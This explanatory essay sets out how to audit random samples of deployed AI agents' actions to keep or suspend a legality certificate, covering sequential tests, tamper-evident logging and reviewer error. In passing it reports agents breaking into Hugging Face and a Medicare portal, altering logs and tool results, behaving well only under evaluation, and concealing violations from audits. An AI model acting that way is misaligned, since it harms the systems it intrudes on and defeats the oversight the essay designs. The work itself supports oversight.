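# Auditing Random Samples of AI Agents' Real Actions: Sequential Tests for Keeping or Suspending a Legality Certificate

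## What a legality certificate claims and why it needs rechecking after release

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by acting on a computer. It sends messages, makes payments and changes files, and each recorded step that affects something outside the agent counts as one action. A legality certificate is a formal statement by an auditor or a public authority that the agent's rate of unlawful actions is acceptable.

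An auditor can issue such a certificate before release, based on tests. The agent then acts for months, for users who were not part of the tests and on software that its developer keeps changing, and the statement may stop being true without anyone noticing. To keep checking it, a sampling audit draws a random sample of the agent's real actions. Reviewers judge whether each action was lawful, and each judgment adds evidence for or against the certificate.

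### Law-following AI and proof of compliance

The idea that an agent's lawfulness should be a condition of using it comes from *Law-Following AI*, by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (*Fordham Law Review*, 2025). The paper concerns agents more capable than those of 2025, able to do any computer task as well as a human expert. It argues that developers should design agents for high-stakes settings, above all government, to refuse illegal actions even when ordered by their principal, the person or body they work for. It calls the opposite type an "AI henchman", which the 2025 preprint describes as loyal to its principal and willing to obey or break the law depending on which serves the principal better.

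Their proposals for implementation begin with the people around the agent. A legislature could place duties on anyone who develops, possesses, deploys or uses one, from a duty of reasonable care on developers to strict liability for deploying an agent that is not law-following. Some enforcement would come after a breach, and could include treating the use of a henchman as negligence in itself, holding principals liable for their agents' torts, punitive damages for reckless developers, civil penalties even where no harm followed, and a right to sue the federal government with fewer immunities. They think these tools are useful but insufficient. They expect that lawless behaviour by a deployed agent will often be difficult or expensive to detect, that causation will be hard to prove, that some companies will be unable to pay judgments against them, and that immunities will weaken suits against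 the state.

For some high-stakes settings, O'Keefe and colleagues want proof before deployment that an agent follows the law. This would first require a technical method for evaluating whether an agent is sufficiently law-following. The law would then require that evaluation and permit deployment only above a minimum score. They are most enthusiastic about this for government roles. They are uncertain about it for private agents, because approval rules could hinder innovation and restrict personal liberty. For these agents they suggest lighter duties, such as disclosing which laws an agent is instructed to follow and how reliably it follows them. They also raise the possibility of AI chips that would run only agents with a certificate from a private or governmental body.

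An agent has to meet the minimum score before deployment, and the penalties apply only after somebody discovers a breach, which the paper predicts will be difficult. The paper says little about how anyone would check a deployed agent in the months between.

### What a test before release leaves open

A test score is evidence about the kind of task in the test. Suppose an evaluator checks 748 randomly chosen actions from a test and finds them all lawful. She can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 250 actions on tasks of that kind are unlawful, since an agent that acted unlawfully 1 time in 250 would produce a sample with no unlawful actions less than 5% of the time. This bound doesn't cover other kinds of task, and real users bring plenty of those.

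In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In Scimex's *Expert Reaction* to the incident, a specialist argued that the same system may behave very differently with other tools, access, time or safeguards. The specialist also argued that the danger had built up over a sequence of actions (finding a vulnerability, obtaining credentials and moving through several systems) that no single benchmark score can capture.

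A henchman that obeys the law only where a breach is likely to be discovered makes this worse. It will behave best during a formal evaluation, at least if it can tell an evaluation from ordinary work, so a law-following agent and a capable henchman would both get high scores.

Updates can also make a certificate out of date. A developer may replace the underlying model, reword the agent's standing instructions or connect it to a new payment service without changing the product name, and the certificate then describes a system that nobody runs any more. Even without an update, an assessment that ends on the day of the certificate can justify a prediction about the agent's later conduct, but it does not limit that conduct or show whether the prediction has failed.

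### The Medicare portal, June to September 2026

A case in Australia shows how long an agent's action can go unnoticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At around four or five in the morning on 19 June, eastern Australian time (18 June in UTC), it turned to a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later wrote to Services Australia, the agency responsible, that the model had got the server to run its commands by submitting them through the portal's public interface, and that it had not needed to log in. OpenAI said the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a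 small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

OpenAI discovered the intrusion almost eight weeks later, on 11 August according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), while reviewing billions of past evaluation and training runs. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, according to Information Age. On 10 September, 83 days after the event, the company emailed Services Australia at an address for tips from the public, and staff found the message the following afternoon. The government had not noticed the intrusion itself, and the prime minister said investigators would also examine why its systems had failed to detect it (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent's Medicare breach 'unacceptable'*).

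The case is weaker evidence than it may look, because the agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and held no certificate that could have failed. It is also unclear whether the agent broke the law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of press coverage, reports that the agent broke no current law and that the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. But Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Jose and Thomas that policymakers should first consider enforcing existing laws against unauthorised intrusion, which points the other way. It is therefore safer to call what happened unauthorised than illegal.

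Neither the operator nor the victim noticed the action when it happened, and it came to light only because people went back through old records. The operator could then choose whether to tell anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, according to Jose in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. An auditor who relies on incident reports will therefore hear about incidents late, and perhaps about only some of them.

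Searching old records for incidents also differs from measuring how often they occur. According to Infobae, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told a hearing in Sydney that the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face break-in and found no similar cases on Australian sites. This finding is useful, but it does not show how many of an agent's actions per thousand are unlawful in some other way.

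### The certificate as a claim about a rate

The violation rate is the share of all the agent's actions in a period that are unlawful. A certificate can then be a falsifiable claim that this rate is no higher than a stated limit, the tolerable rate.

The certificate sets a limit on the rate of violations instead of requiring zero. O'Keefe and colleagues do not expect perfect compliance with every law, partly because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply to a given set of facts. An auditor who reads only a sample also cannot confirm that the rate is exactly zero, because the unread actions might include a violation. One drawback of a rate is that it counts trivial and grave breaches alike, although O'Keefe and colleagues stress that obeying some laws matters much more than obeying others. An authority could address this by setting separate limits for serious offences, but the example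 that follows uses a single limit for simplicity.

An agent might perform 2,000,000 actions a month while its auditor can pay for 60 reviews a day, or 1,800 over a 30-day month. That is 0.09% of the actions. In this example, the tolerable rate of unlawful actions is 1 in 1,000, and the intolerable rate, which the audit must not miss, is 1 in 250. Both rates are illustrative, and choosing real ones would be a policy decision. The agent would commit 2,000 unlawful actions a month at the tolerable rate and 8,000 at the intolerable rate. On average, the month's sample would contain 1.8 of the 2,000 or 7.2 of the 8,000, though the actual count would vary by chance.

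The auditor can make two kinds of error. In a false alarm, the auditor suspends the certificate, halting it until the matter is resolved, although the agent's violation rate is tolerable. In a missed violation, the auditor leaves the certificate in force although the rate is intolerable. In the example, the chance of a false alarm may be at most 1%, and the chance of missing an intolerable rate at most 5%. These limits apply to the whole test, not to each day's look at the data. A violation rate of 1 in 500 falls between the tolerable and intolerable rates. It exceeds what the certificate allows, but the example sets no limit on the chance of missing it, because doing so would require a larger sample.

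### Two questions, and data that answer neither

An auditor can wrongly suspend a certificate or wrongly renew one, so the same record must be checked for evidence supporting each decision. There is enough evidence to suspend if this many violations would be very unlikely at a tolerable violation rate. There is enough to renew if this few would be very unlikely at an intolerable rate. A record may meet neither standard, so too little evidence to suspend is not in itself a reason to renew.

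Suppose that after ten days the auditor has reviewed 600 actions and found no violation. The auditor has no reason to suspend the certificate but cannot yet renew it. An agent with the intolerable violation rate of 1 in 250 would produce the same clean record with probability (1 − 1/250)^600, or about 9%, which is over the 5% limit. Renewal requires at least 748 reviews with no violation, which take nearly thirteen days.

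The same reasoning gives a threshold for any number of reviews. The table is based on exact binomial probabilities, under the assumptions that the reviewers' judgments are correct and that the auditor checks the results once, on a day fixed beforehand.

| Reviews | Days | Violations that justify renewal | Violations that justify neither | Violations that justify suspension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
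| 60 | 1 | none possible | 0–1 | 2 or more |
| 600 | 10 | none possible | 0–3 | 4 or more |
| 1,800 | 30 | 0–2 | 3–6 | 7 or more |
| 3,960 | 66 | 0–9 | no such result | 10 or more |

After a month, an agent exactly at the tolerable rate still lands in the middle column about 27% of the time, and one at the intolerable rate about 39% of the time. An auditor who treated every result short of suspension as a pass would leave the certificate in force for 42% of agents at the intolerable rate, against a limit of 5%. It takes about 65 days before a single look can decide between keeping and suspending the certificate whatever the count.

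### Why looking every day raises false alarms

Hardly any auditor would wait 65 days when new reviews arrive every evening. An auditor would naturally run the significance test daily and suspend the certificate at the first significant result. This procedure as a whole exceeds the 1% limit, even though each individual test stays within it.

The simplest version tests each day's 60 reviews separately and suspends the certificate if two or more are violations. For an agent at the tolerable rate, the chance of a suspension on any given day is 0.17%, well below the 1% limit. But the risk recurs every day, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − 0.0017)^30, or about 5%, over 30 days and about 46% over a year. Nearly half of such agents would therefore wrongly lose their certificates within a year, at least temporarily.

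Pooling all reviews from the start reduces the problem, because each day's total overlaps heavily with the previous day's, but doesn't remove it. If the auditor recalculates the threshold every evening from all reviews so far, always at the 1% level, an agent at the tolerable rate has about a 2.7% chance of a false alarm in the first 30 days. That chance keeps rising and approaches certainty if the checks continue indefinitely. This happens because the worst day in the record decides whether the agent is suspended. The running count drifts above and below its average by chance, and an auditor who stops at the first significant result catches it at a peak and never counts the ordinary days that would have followed. Renewal has the same problem in reverse, since an auditor who renews on the first evening when the record looks good enough gives an agent at the intolerable rate a new chance every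 day to pass by luck.

Fixing the date of a single look in advance would restore the guarantees, but the agent could break the law many times before that date. At the intolerable rate, the agent in the example would commit about 17,600 unlawful actions in 66 days, even if the violations in the sample had made the answer fairly obvious by the second week. The auditor needs thresholds that account for daily looks from the outset, which formal stopping rules such as Wald's sequential test provide.

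## Drawing a random sample from an agent's real actions

The thresholds for suspending or renewing the certificate work only if the 60 actions that reviewers read each day are a fair sample of everything the agent did. The auditor therefore needs a complete list of the agent's actions, called a sampling frame, and a way of choosing from it that neither the agent nor its operator can influence. Much of the protection comes from the order of the steps. A system outside the agent's control first records every action. The operator then closes the day's list and seals it so that any later change can be detected, and the auditor draws the sample only after that.

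### Recording every action outside the agent's control

An agent acts by calling tools, which are ordinary programs that do things like send email or move money. A good place to record these actions is a gateway between the agent and its tools that holds the passwords and payment credentials. The agent then can't act without going through the gateway, which stores the time, the tool, the full request and the result. If the agent kept its own log, the auditor would be sampling from the agent's account of its conduct. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), some agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tried to modify local logs, although these were not the authoritative record.

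Before recording starts, the operator also has to decide which steps count as actions, because an operator who decided afterwards could leave out whatever looked bad. Reading a file in the agent's own workspace affects nothing outside it. A request to another organisation's server should count even if it only fetches data, because reading without permission can itself be the offence, and the agent in the Medicare case did little else. The audit protocol in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) has auditors document the population behind every record they rely on, along with any exclusions and the reasons for them, so that a third party can re-derive the exclusions.

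Even small omissions from the list matter when the tolerable rate is 1 in 1,000. The example agent performs about 66,667 actions on an average day. If the list leaves out 67 of them, the missing actions could include as many violations as the certificate tolerates, and if it leaves out 267, they could include enough to reach an intolerable rate. A larger sample would not help, since the auditor can draw only from the list. Outside records might help, because the auditor can compare the number of payments on the list with the bank's statement and the number of messages with the mail server's count. Actions that the auditor may not read are a different problem, because they are on the list and the auditor can count them.

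Keeping only summaries of an agent's records would save space and retain less private material, but later checks would miss any fact the summaries left out. For this reason, *Write Once, Check Many* (2026) advises organisations to keep the raw records even though it proposes condensing them into reusable ledgers for compliance checks.

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to keep logs once its rules for high-risk systems apply. High-risk systems are those used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring, or as safety components of products, so an ordinary office agent may not be covered. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep the logs under its control for a period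 suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the period.

Six months would have covered the Medicare intrusion, which OpenAI found in records almost eight weeks old. It may be too short for the records in an audit sample if a suspension based on them is still in dispute after six months. The three articles also don't require a complete list of actions, or that records be stored where the system cannot reach them, so a company could comply with all three and still have no usable sampling frame.

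### Closing the list before the draw

At midnight the operator closes the list of actions completed that day and computes a cryptographic hash of it, a short string that acts as a fingerprint. The operator sends the hash to the auditor before the draw. Changing even one payment amount would change the hash, so the auditor can detect any later alteration. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient data structures for tamper-evident logging* (2009) arranges such hashes in a tree. With a tree over 66,667 records, the auditor can check that a drawn record belongs to the list by using about 17 other hashes, without holding the remaining records. The hash does not show that the list was complete or accurate when the operator closed it.

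The auditor then numbers the entries and picks 60 at random. The operator must not control the random numbers. At the intolerable rate, a sample of 60 contains no violation about 79% of the time, so an operator who could redraw would rarely need more than two attempts to get such a sample. Some election auditors prevent this by rolling dice in public and feeding the result into a published random number generator, so that anyone can repeat the selection.

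*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a system of budgets and permissions for long-lived assistants, randomises its audits because it considers a predictable audit equivalent to no audit if the agent is gaming the system. Drawing the sample after the list of actions has closed goes further, because there is no selection for the agent to learn while it is acting. *Blindfold* (Zhu, Zuo and Sun, 2026) shows that a draw made after an action is final cannot bias the estimate through that action. In the paper's simulation, an agent that knew the selection in advance attempted a violation in 79.2% of 500 episodes, while the audit's estimate was 0%.

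Drawing the sample after the agent has acted is too late to stop the action. It also requires the operator to keep the evidence until the draw, and Zhu and colleagues point out that some retention policies forbid this. Under those policies, an auditor would have to examine the action as it happens and make sure that the agent cannot tell.

### Why the agent's own behaviour need not be random

An agent's actions depend on one another. It may repeat a mistake throughout a task, and one bad instruction can produce hundreds of unlawful messages within an hour. This dependence looks like a serious problem because the binomial calculations behind the thresholds assume independent observations.

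Once the operator has closed the list of actions, the number of unlawful ones is fixed, even if nobody knows it yet, so all the chance in the result comes from the auditor's random draw. If 267 of the 66,667 actions are unlawful, each draw has a chance of about 1 in 250 of picking one, whatever caused them and whenever they occurred.

If the 267 violations happen in one unbroken run every night, an auditor who reads 60 consecutive actions a day, starting at a random point, will hit that run on only about 0.5% of days. This auditor has an 86% chance of seeing nothing unlawful in a whole month. An auditor who draws 60 separate actions at random each day will find 7.2 violations a month on average and has less than a 0.1% chance of finding none.

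The 60 draws are slightly dependent because the auditor doesn't draw the same action twice. With 66,667 entries to draw from, this reduces the variance of the count by less than 0.1%, so the auditor can ignore the dependence.

The violation rate may change from day to day, and the agent or its operator may react to earlier findings. But the draw from each new list is still fair, so the chance that a reviewed action is unlawful equals that day's rate. Sequential tests based on e-values, a measure of evidence that an auditor can update after every review, require few assumptions beyond this.

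If the agent performs 20,000 actions on Sunday and 100,000 on Monday, and the auditor draws 60 from each day, each Sunday action is five times as likely to be sampled as each Monday action. Violations that cluster on busy days would be underrepresented. The simplest remedy is to draw the same fraction every day, which at 0.09% means 18 reviews on Sunday and 90 on Monday. If the reviewers can't handle 90, the auditor has to weight the results to correct for the unequal chances of selection.

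### Single actions or whole tasks

Some actions are unlawful only as part of a sequence. An agent might look up a customer's address, find out when she is away, and send both facts to a stranger. A reviewer who saw only the first step would find nothing wrong. This is a reason to sample whole tasks, from the user's request to the end.

Sampling whole tasks usually gives the auditor less information per review, because actions in the same task tend to resemble each other. If the example agent's tasks average 40 actions, it performs 50,000 tasks a month, and the budget of 1,800 reviews covers 45 of them. A standard correction divides the number of reviews by 1 + (40 − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the lawfulness of two actions in the same task. With ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 4.9, so the 1,800 reviews carry about as much information as 367 independent ones. If every task is either entirely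 lawful or entirely unlawful, they carry only as much as 45.

The claim in the certificate changes too. If each of the 2,000 unlawful actions a month at the tolerable rate falls in a different task, 4% of tasks contain a violation. If each affected task contains 20 of them, only 0.2% do. An authority that cares about tasks therefore has to set a separate limit for them. It also has to decide when a task ends, because an assistant that works on one job for weeks would otherwise stay off the list until the job ended.

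A compromise, used in the example, is to draw single actions but let the reviewer read as much of the surrounding task as she needs to judge each one. The reading takes longer, but the draws remain independent and the certificate's limit of 1 in 1,000 still refers to individual actions. Long tasks supply more of the sample, since a given draw is 100 times as likely to come from a task of 400 actions as from a task of four. This is correct for estimating a rate per action, but it means the sample does not represent typical tasks.

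### Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 real agent tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. The calls came through Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. Anthropic's model Claude scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers grouped similar calls and averaged the scores.

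Most calls were low-risk. Software engineering made up nearly half of the calls. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, but that figure is probably too high, because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls in the sample, appeared irreversible, for instance an email to a customer.

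The study did not assess whether the calls were lawful, and its design would make that hard to determine. Anthropic could not link separate API requests into sessions, so it had to assess each call without seeing the whole sequence. It could not tell whether a financial trade was real or simulated, and it suspected that many of the riskiest calls were security evaluations. Privacy rules kept researchers from inspecting the data by hand. The published clusters also leave out activities with too few calls or customers, which is sensible for privacy but would remove the kind of rare event that an audit is meant to find.

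With nearly a million calls, the sampling error is tiny. A larger sample would not reduce the remaining uncertainty about what each call did and whether Claude classified it correctly. This favours sampling from the operator's gateway, where payments are recorded as payments, over sampling from the model provider's traffic. Anthropic had reason to use its API data, which cover thousands of customers, while a single gateway covers one. An audit of one certified agent doesn't need that breadth.

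### Reviewing riskier actions more often

Most reviews in a uniform sample go to harmless actions. An auditor could instead have a program score every action on the closed list for risk, with payments to new recipients scoring high, for example, and calendar edits scoring low. She could then give half of the daily reviews to the riskiest 5%.

The raw count of violations would now overstate the violation rate, so each violation gets a weight equal to its group's share of all actions divided by that group's share of the reviews. For the riskiest 5% this is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, and for the rest it is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9. The estimated violation rate is the sum of the weights of the violations found, divided by the number of reviews. Suppose a month's 1,800 reviews find 20 violations in the riskier group and one among the rest. The raw rate would be more than 1 in 100. The weighted sum is 20 × 0.1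 + 1 × 1.9 = 3.9, and dividing it by 1,800 gives a rate of about 1 in 460.

The method goes back to Horvitz and Thompson (1952). The estimate is correct on average even if the risk scores are poor, as long as the auditor knows each action's chance of selection and no chance is zero. Poor scores make the estimate less precise, however. When violations are rare, the number of reviews needed for a given precision is proportional to the average weight of the agent's violations. If a share f of all violations falls in the riskiest 5%, that average is 0.1f + 1.9(1 − f).

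| Share of violations in the riskiest 5% of actions | Reviews needed to match 1,800 uniform reviews |
|---|---|
| 5% (no concentration) | 3,258 |
| 50% | 1,800 |
| 80% | 828 |
| 95% | 342 |

Weighting the sample towards a riskier group of actions saves reviews only if more than half of the violations are in that group. Anthropic's finding that most calls are low-risk suggests that a small high-risk group exists, but doesn't show that unlawful actions belong to it. For example, most scoring programs would rate sending thousands of routine messages that break a marketing law as low-risk. An auditor could begin with a uniform sample and shift reviews towards the riskier group once she knows where violations occur.

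A clean record is also weaker evidence under weighted sampling. With uniform sampling, 748 lawful reviews in a row are enough for renewal. If half of the reviews come from the riskiest 5% of actions, the auditor has to allow for the possibility that all violations are in the other 95%. She then needs 710 lawful reviews from that 95% alone, or 1,420 in total, which takes nearly 24 days instead of 13. But if the agent is at the intolerable rate and 90% of its violations are in the riskiest 5%, weighted sampling finds about 2.2 violations a day, compared with 0.24 for uniform sampling.

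Weighted samples also work with tests that an auditor checks every day. Zhu and colleagues trace the audit design they study to Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro's *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024). That method decides whether to request a label, meaning a judgment, for each incoming item, and its guarantee holds at every point in time. The auditor weights each label by the inverse of its chance of selection, which is the same correction as the weights of 0.1 and 1.9, up to a constant factor. Very small chances of selection cause trouble because they produce large weights. If 95% of the reviews went to the riskiest 5% of actions, a single violation among the other actions would have a weight of 19, and one reviewer's mistake could swing the evidence.

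Reviewing every action that a program flags as suspicious can exceed reviewers' capacity. A program that flagged 1% of the example agent's actions would produce 667 cases a day for reviewers who can read 60. In *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026) model a regulator in this position and find that partial investment in AI monitoring can produce congestion instead of deterrence. When human review is the bottleneck, the share of false flags matters as much as how much the system detects. The auditor can keep the workload fixed by sampling within the flagged group, and can still use the weights to estimate the overall rate.

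### When random audits deter violations

An audit may also change what the agent does. The economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden study this in *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?* (2026), a working paper that Market Business News summarises. In their model, a provider sets the agent's objective and decides when to inspect. The agent can take an authorised path or an unauthorised one, and it can put effort into making an unauthorised path harder to detect.

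In the model, rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of a violation survives attempts to conceal it, the agent does not learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider can build strong enough penalties into the agent's objective.

A simplified calculation shows how these conditions depend on each other. Suppose a violation brings the agent a gain g, the chance of an audit is q, the evidence survives with probability s, and the agent loses L if it is detected. The agent expects to lose by violating if q × s × L is larger than g. In the example q is 0.09%, so the penalty has to be more than 1,111 times the gain if the evidence always survives, and more than 2,222 times the gain if it survives half of the time. If it never survives, no penalty is large enough. This is why the gateway's record matters for deterrence as well as for measurement, and why Gans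 and Holden find that higher penalties alone can't guarantee detection when an agent can easily erase all the evidence.

Their model also implies that more frequent inspection deters some agents but gives those that still break the rules a stronger reason to hide it, so audit results can overstate the improvement. Suppose the example agent commits 8,000 unlawful actions a month, all visible to reviewers, so that the sample contains 7.2 on average. After stricter audits it commits 6,000, but reviewers can recognise only a third of them. The sample now shows 1.8 on average, the same as for an agent at the tolerable rate. Detected violations have fallen by 75% but actual violations by only 25%, and the agent is still at three times the tolerable rate.

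The result is theoretical, and Gans and Holden did not test their proposals in a working company. An agent trained in the usual way may not weigh gains against penalties as the model assumes, and a provider may not be able to set the agent's objective that precisely. Gans and Holden also suggest reducing what an agent gains from a violation, for example by giving it credit for stopping when it can't complete a task safely. If only completion earns credit, an agent with an impossible task loses nothing by trying something unauthorised.

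Deterrence may also weaken with experience. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) applies a formal model of many interacting agents to the Hugging Face attack. The model does not include learning, but the paper predicts that agents who watch others break the rules for days without consequence will lower their estimate of the risk, unless detection is sometimes real and visible. At 60 reviews a day, the example audit would catch an agent violating at the intolerable rate about once every four days on average, and most of its violations would never have any consequence.

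## Deciding whether a sampled action was unlawful

After the auditor draws the day's 60 actions, a reviewer has to decide whether each one was lawful. Suppose an online shop's agent sent a delivery company a message containing a customer's name, address and order history. This could be a routine part of fulfilling an order, or it could breach data protection law if the customer had objected or the shop had no contract covering the transfer. The reviewer can't tell which from the message alone.

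### The records a reviewer needs

The reviewer needs to know what the user asked for, what the agent had read, what permission it had and what the action did. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that collects much of this. Providers deposit money to back specific promises about their agents' conduct, and a user receives a payout if the records show a broken promise. For every tool call, the software records the tool, the exact request, the reported result and any permission decision. It also records who or what gave the permission and which call it covered, so an approval to email Alice can't be used to justify an email to Bob.

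On three benchmarks of simulated tasks, the programmed rules detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. The figure rose to 79.8% when Hua and colleagues changed the software on two of the benchmarks to record facts such as the user's consent in a fixed format. The rules also produced 22 false findings, 15 because the records lacked structured data and seven because the rules were ambiguous. In one of the 15, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to their wife and gave her address in the request, but the rule flagged the email because the address wasn't on the structured list of recipients. The rules were policies, not laws, but a reviewer of legality would face the same problems.

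Even a complete log of tool calls lacks some of the evidence. The delivery contract and the customer's objection are in the shop's files, so the auditor needs a right to request them. If the agent ran a command on a server, the log shows the command but perhaps not everything it changed. The recorded result may also be false. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in which the research groups METR and Redwood Research found that agents had altered their tool calls' results in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

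### Which law applies, and who decides

The user, the operator and the person affected may be subject to three different legal systems. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describes dependence on jurisdiction as an inherent limitation of many evaluations of legal AI. A certificate therefore has to list the laws it covers, and reviewers have to apply them as they stood when the agent acted.

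One test of legality in the proceedings is to predict what a court would do, which gives every reviewer the same question to answer. But an operator who wants to contest a finding also needs reasons. The proceedings describe argument graphs, which set out each step from the facts to the legal conclusion. An audit could use a simpler form, with one line for each element of the offence and a reference to the record that supports it.

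Some legal elements are hard to apply to an AI agent. Many laws require a mental state, such as intent. Most workshop participants favoured some form of interpretivism for AI systems, ascribing whatever mental state best explains the behaviour, but many remained sceptical of ascribing any mental state. Other laws ask whether conduct was reasonable, and scholars disagree about whether an agent should meet the standard of a reasonable person or a higher one. An auditor could avoid some of these problems by asking whether a human employee with the same instructions and information would have broken the law by doing the same thing.

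Courts have the final say on legality, but they can't rule on 60 actions a day. Instead, one lawyer might judge each action, a second might independently review every action the first judged unlawful, and a third might decide when the two disagree. Their finding is only a prediction of how a court would rule.

The law is unsettled for some actions, and the auditor needs a rule for these before drawing the sample. Suppose a month's 1,800 reviews contain three clear violations and five actions on which the lawyers can't agree. Three violations justify neither renewal nor suspension, while eight would justify suspension, so the result depends on how the auditor counts the five. An authority could count an action as a violation only if most of a panel expects a court to find it unlawful. It could also publish the disputed actions separately, so that a regulator or legislature can clarify the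 law for later actions.

### How often legal experts agree

In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured how closely people with legal training agree about compliance with the EU's AI Act. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk AI systems. Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers scored the excerpts from 1 to 5 for the probability of compliance with one article of the Act, and each excerpt received three scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.651. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s.

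Much of the disagreement came from two annotators, one much harsher and one much more lenient than the rest. Without them alpha would have been 0.786. *LEXam* (2025) reports a similar pattern among three legal experts who scored 50 answers to law questions on a scale of 0 to 10. Their scores had a correlation of 0.70, so they ranked the answers in roughly the same order, but the scores differed by 1.95 points on average. In an audit, a strict reviewer will report more violations than a lenient one for the same agent. The auditor should therefore assign actions to reviewers at random and have them all judge some of the same cases.

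Reviewers may agree more often when they answer smaller questions. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), two legal experts scored answers as a whole and then judged each separate point in them. Their agreement on correctness rose by 11% when they judged point by point, which supports using a form with one line per legal element.

None of these studies asked lawyers to judge logged actions. The AI Act is also a hard case because courts have not yet interpreted it. Lawyers would probably agree more often about an obviously fraudulent payment. The studies don't provide the error rates an audit needs, but they make it implausible that a reviewer would never be wrong.

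### Language models as legal reviewers

Language models could read far more than 60 actions a day. Marino and colleagues gave ten models the same excerpts as their experts. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was within one point of the median expert on all but 7 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini scored higher than the median expert on 54.2% of excerpts and lower on only 1.7%, so it was much too lenient. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh made it less lenient but worsened its scores on the other three measures.

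In *LEXam*, a panel of models came closer to the average of any two of the three experts than the remaining expert did. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The Lawfare proceedings warn that findings in this area become outdated quickly, and list reasons why a benchmark may not predict real performance, such as unrepresentative inputs or the leaking of test questions into training data.

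A reviewer can also agree with humans most of the time and still make too many errors for an audit. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a language model graded answers to questions about statutes, and its grades matched those of human raters 88.3% of the time. The raters called 72% of the answers correct, and the model marked 15% of those incorrect. That error rate is tolerable in the benchmark because more than a quarter of the answers were incorrect. In an audit, a reviewer that wrongly condemned 15% of lawful actions would report violations in about 15% of the actions of an agent that never broke the law.

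Models can also miss most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that a model judging live transaction agents recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. If a reviewer caught only a fifth of unlawful actions and made no false findings, an agent at the intolerable rate of 1 in 250 would appear to be at 1 in 1,250, which is below the tolerable rate.

Models are also less reliable on rules that cover events spread over time. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, give the example of a valid invoice that a company must eventually pay, perhaps months later. In their experiments, models became less accurate as the gap between events and the number of rules grew. Results were better when a model labeled the individual events and a formal logic program decided whether the sequence broke the rule. With this method, even small models matched or exceeded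 the strongest models working alone. It only works for rules that someone can write in the formal language, so it suits payment deadlines better than standards such as reasonableness.

### What reviewer errors do to the measured rate

Two numbers describe a reviewer's errors. Sensitivity is the share of unlawful actions that the reviewer recognises, and the false-positive rate is the share of lawful actions that the reviewer wrongly calls unlawful. Together they determine how often the reviewer will report a violation:

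observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%. These figures are illustrative, and the false-positive rate is much lower than in most of the studies above.

| | Tolerable rate | Intolerable rate |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.10% (1 in 1,000) | 0.40% (1 in 250) |
| Correct findings per 100,000 reviews | 80 | 320 |
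| False findings per 100,000 reviews | 500 | 498 |
| Observed rate | 0.58% | 0.82% |
| Share of findings that are false | 86% | 61% |

Lawful actions are so common that even a tiny error rate on them produces more findings than the real violations do. If an agent broke the law at the tolerable rate, an auditor who ignored these errors would expect 1.8 findings a month but get 10.4 on average. Since seven findings in 1,800 reviews justify suspension, she would wrongly suspend the agent about nine times in ten.

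If she knows both error rates exactly, she can test for 0.58% against 0.82% instead. These observed rates differ by a factor of only 1.4, rather than the factor of four between the true rates, so telling them apart takes more reviews. A single look that can decide either way takes about 19,000 reviews, or nearly 320 days, compared with 65 days for perfect reviewers. Wald's sequential test stops as soon as the evidence suffices. Compared with the same test using perfect reviewers, it needs on average about four times as many reviews at the tolerable rate and nearly six times as many at the intolerable one.

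Overlooked violations do less damage than false findings, but they still matter. If the reviewer makes no false findings but recognises only 80% of violations, an agent at the intolerable rate would pass the renewal test of 748 clean reviews 9% of the time instead of 5%. The auditor would need 935 clean reviews to bring that back to 5%.

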